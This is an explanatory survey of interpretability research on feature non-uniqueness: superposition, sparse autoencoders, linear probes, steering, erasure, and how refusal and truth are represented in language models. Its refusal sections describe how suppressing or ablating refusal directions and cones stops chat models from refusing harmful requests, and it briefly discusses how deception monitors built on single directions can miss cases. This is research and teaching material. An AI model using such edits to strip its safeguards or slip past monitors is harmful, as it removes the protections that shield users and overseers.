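# Feature non-uniqueness in neural networks: behaviours on several directions, split sparse-autoencoder features and probe shortcuts

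## What is a feature, and what would a unique set of features be?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. In a large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every piece of the text so far. Each of these lists is an *activation*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what networks do from their internal workings, and they often start by breaking activations into parts that a person can name, such as "this text is in French", "this passage mentions a dog" or "this request is harmful". They call these parts features, but disagree about whether a network has one correct set of features or many sets that serve equally well.

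### Activations, directions and superposition

A toy network takes drawings of a single coloured shape as input, and one of its layers has an activation of two numbers. A blue circle produces the activation (1, 0), a red square (0, 1), a blue square (1, 1) and a red circle (0, 0). On a plane, changing the colour from red to blue moves the activation one step to the right, and changing the shape from circle to square moves it one step up. Each step defines a *direction*, a vector of length 1 along which activations can vary.

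Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the general form of this picture, the linear representation hypothesis. It states that an activation is roughly a sum of feature strengths times fixed directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in $x$. The strengths vary from drawing to drawing, but the directions are fixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025, though not all in the same sense. Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which seem to lie on a circle, are evidence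 against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to be about one specific model, location in that model, feature and dataset.

We describe features as directions because a feature need not correspond to a single number in the layer. In the toy layer each feature does, but if we rotate every activation by 45 degrees and apply the opposite rotation just before the next layer, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Both numbers now respond to both blue and square, although the two directions are still perpendicular. A single number, or *neuron*, that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and such neurons are common in language models.

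Another cause is that a network may need more than the two perpendicular directions that fit in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case that can be applied to the drawings. If red, green and blue lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other, a blue drawing reads 1 along the blue direction and −½ along each of the others. Replacing the negative readings with zero makes all three correct. But if a drawing has all three colours in equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can tell it from a blank page.

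*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, on directions that overlap. It works well when features seldom occur together. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with $n$, so there is room for many more features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

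Superposition also makes uniqueness a real problem. The three colour directions add up to zero, so the blue drawing's activation can equally be described as "blue at strength 1", "blue at 2, red at 1, green at 1" or "blue at 5, red at 4, green at 4". Even someone who knows the three directions can't tell from the activation alone which description is right.

Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of *feature* and were not quite happy with any of them. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because *cat* and *car* look like two features, while *cat + car* looks like a mixture of them. "Any property a human can understand" excludes properties that a network may have learned but people have not discovered. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability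 Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word both for the thing inside the network that carries information and for the information it carries. It helps to reserve *feature* for the property (blueness) and *direction* for a carrier, because one feature may have several carriers.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

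$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the full set of columns is the *dictionary*. So $\hat h$ is again a sum of strengths times directions, plus a constant. Training lowers the average of this loss:

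$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength in use, and $\lambda$ sets how much error a given saving in strength is worth. Designers usually hold each column of the decoder at length 1, and Barez and colleagues explain why: otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen all the columns to match, which would cut the penalty without making $z$ any sparser. (Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest strengths.)

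The penalty determines which of the competing sums has the lowest loss. For the blue drawing above, "blue at 1" has a penalty of $\lambda$ and "blue at 2, red at 1, green at 1" has a penalty of $4\lambda$, so the penalty favours the sensible description. It doesn't always do so. In the layer with blue along one axis and square along the other, suppose that every square in the training drawings happens to be blue. A dictionary of "blue" and "square" rebuilds a blue square from two strengths of 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary of "blue" and a diagonal "blue square" rebuilds it from a single strength of about 1.41, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries rebuild every training drawing perfectly, so the one with the odd compound entry has the lower loss. It fails only on a red square, which its two directions can't produce because strengths can't be negative.

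Each unit of an SAE is called a *latent*. Its encoder part determines when it fires, meaning that its strength is above zero, and its decoder part is the direction it then adds. Latents are produced by fitting the SAE, so whether one matches a feature has to be checked. Much of the literature blurs this distinction by calling latents features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) openly adopts that usage, though its title illustrates how the name can mislead.

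### Probes, steering and erasure

An SAE produces an unlabelled list of features. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it more directly with a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$. Training picks $w$ and $b$ so that the score predicts a label, such as "blue" or "not blue". The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If three blue drawings score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two other drawings score 0.5 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83.

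Probes yield directions, and so do SAEs, and the standard way to compare two directions $a$ and $b$ is their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the drawings, blue and square have a cosine of 0, any two of the three superposed colours have −0.5, and "blue" and the diagonal "blue square" have 0.71. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a value of 0.2 is far above chance, even though the directions are still 78 degrees apart. Whether that counts as "the same direction" depends on the purpose of the comparison.

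A good score shows that a classifier can find the information, but researchers have to intervene to test whether the network uses it. *Steering* adds a vector to the activation while the network runs. Adding (0, 1) to the activation of a blue circle gives the later layers what they would have received for a blue square. The reading for blue doesn't change, because the two directions are perpendicular. Steering has side effects with the superposed colours, where adding the red vector to a blue drawing cuts the reading along blue from 1 to ½.

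*Linear erasure* removes a concept from a model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) defines the standard: after the edit, no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this means both groups have the same average activation. The paper's method, also called LEACE, meets this standard with the smallest average squared change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that a linear probe fitted to optimality after the edit gives every input the same score, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. Erasure also alters features correlated with the concept. If squares are more common among blue drawings than among others, squareness predicts blueness, so an edit that erases blue must also alter the reading of squareness.

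### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, state what a fully satisfactory list of features would have to be. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is:

- unique, so that there are no variant lists;
- complete, so that it leaves out nothing the network represents;
- atomic, so that no unit divides into simpler ones.

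Their example uses drawings of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A list of six units (red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle) describes every drawing with two active units. A list of nine (blue square, red circle and so on) describes every drawing with one. The list of nine is complete but not atomic, while a list of only the three colours is atomic but not complete. Uniqueness is the hardest condition to check, because finding one good list does not show whether another exists.

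Uniqueness is easy to confuse with *identifiability*. Suppose that a true dictionary $D^*$ and sparse strengths $z^*$ generate the activations, so that $h = D^* z^*$ plus noise. A method identifies them if it recovers both, apart from changes of order and scale. Identifiability therefore assumes that a true dictionary exists and concerns whether the data determine it. Failing to recover a dictionary doesn't show whether a true one exists.

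### Where uniqueness can fail

The network itself may be redundant. If each drawing comes with a caption, one direction might represent the colour of the ink and another the word "blue" in the caption. The two nearly always occur together, so later layers can use either to identify the colour. This redundancy is in the model, so a better method would not reduce the two directions to one. Barez and colleagues warn of the same possibility for refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. A direction that switches refusal on and off need not be the only thing in the model that represents it.

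However, two dissimilar vectors with the same effect are not, by themselves, evidence that the model stores the behaviour twice. Suppose the layer had a third number that no later layer used. Steering with (0, 1, 0) and with (0, 1, 5) would then have identical effects, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for language models, where later layers are insensitive to so many directions that infinitely many vectors produce equivalent behaviour.

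The dictionary can vary even when the model stores a feature on only one direction. An SAE's latents depend on its size, $\lambda$ and its random initialisation. A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent (*feature splitting*). If two latents both fire on blue, the model may have two carriers, or the SAE may be representing one carrier with two latents.

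The training labels may not determine which direction a probe uses. If every blue training drawing is a square and every square is blue, a probe for "square" can use the second number, the first, or any mixture that adds the two, and still have an AUROC of 1. A probe that uses colour has taken a *shortcut*, which only a red square or a blue circle would expose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the strong general claim that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge without limit on unobserved data.

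Non-uniqueness matters in practice because researchers want to use the features they find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and modifying their internal mechanisms. If five directions track deception equally well, a monitor can use any of them that still tracks deception in situations unlike the training data, which a shortcut won't do. A monitor that relies on a single latent may miss cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for editing, because removing a behaviour requires finding every direction the model can fall back on, and a successful test on one direction doesn't show how many others there are.

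Williams and colleagues question whether there was ever good reason to search for a single correct list of features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a network may likewise allow several decompositions, each useful for some purpose. That is a reasonable position about explanation, but the choice of decomposition still matters when editing a network. Someone may delete a latent that fires on blue squares and believe they have removed blue, while leaving the network's representation of blue circles and blue triangles unchanged.

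## Why would training put related information on correlated directions?

Training often gives features overlapping directions, so deleting one feature can alter others. This would not happen if every direction were perpendicular to all the others. The reasons for the overlap are easiest to study in toy networks, where researchers choose the features and can look up each one's direction.

### Overlap as noise

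Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze a list $f$ of $d$ feature values into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $d$, and then restore the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the vector for feature $i$. The network uses it both to write the feature into $h$ and to read it out. If two vectors overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the other, and this unwanted part is called *interference*.

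When features are independent and the network has no ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds more loss through interference than it removes, so training stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. A ReLU reduces interference by setting negative readings to zero, so two features on opposite directions disturb each other only when both are present. A negative bias $b$ also removes small positive interference, although it shrinks the correct readings slightly.

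Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, where two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single hidden number. The first feature adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. The ReLU network recovers either feature correctly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they cancel and the network recovers neither, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always outputting 0 for the second gives an error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error when $p$ is below ½. For features present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

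On this account, related features are bad candidates for overlapping directions because they often occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with pairs of features that always appeared at the same time. With two pairs in a plane, training placed the two members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, there was no room for this, so the members of each pair ended up side by side. As the features became more common, pairs began to merge into a single direction that represented their sum. In these early experiments, correlated features overlapped only when there wasn't enough space to keep them at right angles.

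### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap between correlated features can be useful in itself. They split the network's reconstruction of a feature into two parts:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

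Suppose that two words always occur together and the network has one hidden number for both. If each word has a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, its own signal contributes only ½ to its reading, but interference from the other word adds another ½. The total is 1, which is correct, and when neither word occurs, both readings are 0. This depends on the correlation, because if one word occurred alone, both readings would be ½.

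The same thing can happen with many features. Features that rise and fall together vary in fewer independent ways than there are features. If this number of independent ways (the *rank* of their covariance) is at most $m$, a network without a ReLU can restore all the features perfectly by projecting onto the subspace in which they vary. If each feature is measured from its average, the interference on feature $i$ is then exactly $(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2) f_i$, the part missing from its own signal.

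Such a solution also needs much smaller weights. To store features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about $d$. In the projection, the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of the matrix $W^\top W$ and add up to $m$:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2 \approx d \quad\text{(separate storage)}, \qquad \lVert W\rVert_F^2 = m \quad\text{(projection)}$$

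For 10,000 features ($d$) and 1,000 hidden numbers ($m$), the totals are 10,000 for separate storage and 1,000 for the projection. *Weight decay*, a common part of training, penalises large weights and so favours the projection. A tight bottleneck, with $m$ far below $d$, widens the gap between the totals and also leaves less room for separate storage.

Real data are only approximately low-rank, so the projection leaves some errors, but the ReLU and the negative bias can still remove many of them. Prieto and colleagues find both mechanisms in the same networks, but they have no complete theory of when each one dominates. One test used twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, as months are. With fewer than six hidden numbers, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made all the features perpendicular.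 The correlations were the same each time, so they can't determine the arrangement by themselves.

In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), small weight decay produced strong superposition and large weight decay produced weak superposition. This seems to contradict the argument about weight decay, but the paper counts a feature as represented only if its vector is longer than ½. In a projection from 10,000 features to 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1 (a length of about 0.32), so this count would miss most of the features even if the network restored them well. Weight decay shortens vectors in both models, and how much this harms reconstruction depends on how much of the lost signal correlated features can replace.

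### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues then used real text, taking the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each example is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Such a list is called a *bag of words* because it ignores word order. The network had to compress and restore about 1.6 million of these lists. Each word counts as one feature, so the features are known in advance, while the correlations between them come from real writing.

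With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' vectors formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. A cluster of scientific words had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 hidden dimensions, but adding weight decay during training brought them back, as the weight-norm argument predicts.

January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the twelve month vectors form a ring in calendar order when plotted on their two main axes of variation. No two of these vectors are perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variance in whether they occurred.

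Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with. When the input was "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructed it at only about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word, interference from other words, including "December", brought the reconstructed value closer to 1. A passage that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the months are arranged in a circle and their contributions nearly cancel. "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could barely reconstruct the word alone, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. It would probably miss a mention of the band in an article on an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

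The correlation between "Christmas" and "December" makes it hard to identify a single Christmas direction. The network's reading for "Christmas" partly measures "December", which makes it more accurate. Making the two directions perpendicular would remove evidence that the network relies on.

A network can place a word in a sensible cluster even when it represents that word poorly. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters, because the network had placed them near the words they usually appear with, without storing much about each one. Overlap also varied between groups. As the hidden layer grew, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

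A circle can have causes other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113. No two numbers were correlated in the data, but they still formed circles because the network used their sines and cosines to do the sum. For the months, the same circle appears in the raw word counts before any network has been trained, which supports the explanation by correlation.

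### From word counts to language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study the months circle in both word embeddings and large language models. Word embeddings are vectors that a simple model learns from how often words occur near each other. They prove that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the month vectors must form a closed loop, with a circle as its largest component and smaller ripples on top. The predicted shape matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, such as the one that relates major and minor chords.

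Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle survived at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to the time of year, which affects many other words as well. If January and February both tend to occur near words about snow, their vectors will be similar even if the two names never share a sentence. Two pieces of information can therefore end up on correlated directions because they have a common cause, even if they never occur together.

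This is good evidence that correlations in text shape the geometry of language models, but it doesn't show that language models use interference the way the toy networks do. Prieto and colleagues found the clusters and the circle in a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared, which is still a memory task. A language model has to predict what comes next, and its layers compute new features as well as store old ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

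The toy networks read each feature along the same vector they use to write it, so any overlap causes interference, but later layers of a language model can read along a different vector. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), reading the first along its own direction also picks up 0.71 of the second, while reading along (1, −1) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Separate reading vectors can remove all the interference only if there are no more features than dimensions, but they can reduce it even when there are more. Shi and colleagues calculate that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, spread as evenly as possible, the best separate reading vectors cut the error of a linear readout by a factor of $d/m$, which would be ten for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The angle between two features' directions in a language model is therefore a poor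 guide to how much they interfere with each other.

A deeper limitation is that the toy experiments begin with a list of features. In the Wikipedia experiment, "Christmas" is a feature because the researchers made it one of the 10,000 inputs. Such an experiment can show how training arranges the features on a given list, but not whether a language model has one correct list.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

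Correlation makes separate directions harder to find, but it can also make the overall arrangement more predictable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The classifier receives several numbers for each class, passes them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and has to pick the class whose numbers have the largest total. For each type of data, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which gave 45 pairs to compare.

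They listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of class directions in each network, then calculated the correlation between the lists from two networks. A score of 1 means the same classes are close together in both, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Rotating all of a network's activations together doesn't affect the score. They also looked for small input changes that made one network choose the wrong class, and checked whether these attacks worked on the other network.

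| Features in the training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| All correlated in a cycle | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

When features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one a network learns. Far fewer arrangements work when the features form a cycle. Attacks also transfer between networks, which is a useful second check because it shows that similar geometry makes networks fail in similar ways.

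The paired features in this experiment ended up at right angles, whereas correlated words in the Wikipedia experiment overlapped. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A classifier has to determine which of two classes has more evidence, so confusing two that often appear together would lead to errors. A network that only has to restore both features can use the signal from each to help restore the other. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on the training objective as well as on the correlations.

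A score of 0.17 doesn't show that the networks learned different features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that pack the same $n$ uncorrelated features into $m$ dimensions at random. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, standard similarity measures give a score of roughly $m/n$, so networks with identical features can look almost unrelated. Two networks with fewer features in common can even score higher if they compress them less. Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different seeds on the same features. The raw activations matched poorly, but the features recovered from them matched almost perfectly as long as the layer was wide enough. The decoders used to recover them were trained on the true feature values, which nobody has for a real model. Sparse autoencoders trained without those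 values restored only part of the agreement.

Stevinson and colleagues also found reproducible geometry in image classifiers. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the geometries from different seeds had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, depending on the width of the final bottleneck. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together. But the agreement disappeared when they started from a network already trained on about 14 million other images. Once adapted to the same ten classes, this network classified almost every image correctly, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied randomly between runs. Their explanation is that weaker networks all confuse the same classes, which pulls those classes together, and that without such confusion nothing determines which classes end up next to each other. Greater ability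 may therefore make the arrangement of classes less reproducible, at least in a classifier's final layers.

### One behaviour, several causes

Correlated directions can also have a simpler origin that doesn't require a shortage of space. A chat model might refuse one request because it is for a weapon and another because it is for someone's password. The model has to detect these cases separately, and keeping them apart afterwards is useful because a helpful reply would mention different things in each case.

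Suppose that weapons requests add a direction $a$ to the activation, password requests add a perpendicular direction $b$, and both also add a third perpendicular direction $r$ for refusing, all of equal length. A researcher who compares refused weapons requests with harmless ones finds $a + r$. Another who uses password requests finds $b + r$. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, far above chance in a large model. If later layers respond to $r$, steering with either vector will cause refusals. Each researcher could report a refusal direction and be partly right. A sample containing both kinds of request would give a third direction, between the two.

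However, several causes don't always produce several directions. Stevinson and colleagues studied a small classifier in which several inputs counted as evidence for each class, and only their total mattered. Training gave all the inputs for a class nearly the same direction. Causes are likely to keep separate directions only where a later step depends on the difference between them.

Features can also overlap without sharing a cause. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish *structural* interference, which reflects a real relationship such as the order of the weekdays, from *incidental* interference, where two topics like marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they almost never occur together. Researchers can't tell these apart by cosine similarity alone, so they have to check when the two features are active. This check may still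 miss a carrier that is normally inactive. Ivanov and colleagues cite work on refusal in which "backup" features became active when the experimenters suppressed others.

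## Do refusal, truth and misalignment each lie on one direction?

Researchers have reported one direction each for refusing requests, the truth of a statement, and the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Later work found more directions in each case. Whether these findings refute the original claim depends on whether it was about controlling the behaviour or representing it.

### Refusal

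In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing this direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction was a *difference in means*, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

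Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 categories of request and computed a direction for each. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories clustered together, away from those for incomplete and impossible requests.

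A shared part would produce about this much similarity. In the earlier example, weapons requests gave $a + r$ and password requests gave $b + r$, with a cosine of 0.5. But the cosine alone doesn't prove that $r$ exists. Joad and colleagues compared all but one of the categories with the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from unrelated vectors makes them similar. For example, if $x$, $y$ and $z$ are perpendicular and equally long, $x - z$ and $y - z$ also have a cosine of 0.5.

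Steering provides better evidence that the directions share a part. The test used 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of each group. Rates this high left little room for the directions to differ, but weaker steering showed the same trade-off, with refusals of harmless prompts rising along with refusals of harmful ones. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to refusals stressing that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete questions led to short statements of confusion.

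Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for components shared across refusal categories. For each category, they selected the latents that fired more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A small set of latents recurred across categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few, such as those linked to legal disclaimers. Steering with ten latents from one category reproduced the usual trade-off, while steering with random latents had weak and irregular effects. However, several shared latents seemed to concern harm when interpreted on one dataset and the model's abilities when interpreted on another, so a shared latent doesn't necessarily represent a single feature.

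Removing directions had less uniform effects than steering with them. Removing one category's direction often left most refusals in place, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly. Arithmetic can explain why removal differs from steering. Adding enough of $a + r$ to an activation raises $r$ by any amount, but removing the direction of $a + r$ from a password request, $b + r$, takes away only half of $r$.

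### Cones and independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for vectors that had the desired effects on refusal, instead of averaging activations, and found whole regions of them. They call such a region a *concept cone*. It consists of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative amounts, and every mixture must control the concept:

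$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative amounts because subtracting a direction could weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models.

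A cone doesn't by itself rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along the diagonal of the quarter-plane. The two edges are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the diagonal, so adding either edge, or any direction between them, affects refusal by increasing that same component. In a five-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, each edge still has a cosine of 0.45 with the centre.

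Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Removing one direction leaves the reading along the other unchanged in the same layer, but if the next layer adds the first reading to the second, the second will fall there too. Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular refusal directions for which suppressing either one weakened the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in two models, where steering along a compliant-persona direction suppressed refusal even though its cosines with the refusal direction were only −0.18 and −0.28.

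Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions pass if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to meet this condition and found several that influenced refusal but barely changed the activations' similarity with one another. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several of them together had a larger effect than suppressing one. This is much better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cone is. However, each additional direction had a weaker effect, and the search always used the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

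### Different kinds of refusal

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many directions are needed to control refusal, counting up to the point where adding more no longer improves control. For harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models tested, and several ways of extracting it worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions failed to control its refusals reliably.

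Some of the difference between the two results may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues found the safety directions by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, and the instructed-refusal directions by contrasting refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless prompt. But the safety directions also did little to stop instructed refusals, which suggests that the model produces the two kinds of refusal in different ways. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that activations for mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful ones.

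Training data may explain why safety refusals are so concentrated. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction in a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to training on the first token, or piece of text, of each refusal. Many refusals in the training data began the same way. In small fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, refusal lies on a single direction partly because many training refusals begin with the same phrases.

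### Truth and negation

The evidence for a truth direction comes mostly from probes. Several groups found that a linear probe could separate the activations of true and false statements, even on topics missing from its training data. But probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the direction still separated true negated statements from false ones, but usually scored the false ones higher.

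Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in 2024 with two directions. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. We can then write the activation as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation, $t_G$ is a general truth vector and $t_P$ is a *polarity* vector. Among affirmative statements, truth moves the activation along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated ones, it moves the activation along $t_G - t_P$. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements can't separate the two parts, so it reads roughly their sum. On negated statements, its reading then depends on

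$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

and it gets them backwards whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. If those two vectors are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

The term $\tau p$ is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative for both "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". It tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence is true. A probe trained on affirmative statements can score well by using this match and ignoring the word "not". Data with both affirmative and negated statements make it possible to separate this match from truth, and in Vicidomini's test the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

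### Truth across layers, tasks and instructions

The balance between these two directions changes across a model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, focusing most closely on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on new examples but had an AUROC near zero on negated versions. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both.

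At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In deeper layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to reflect a transition from representing whether the words match to representing whether the sentence is true.

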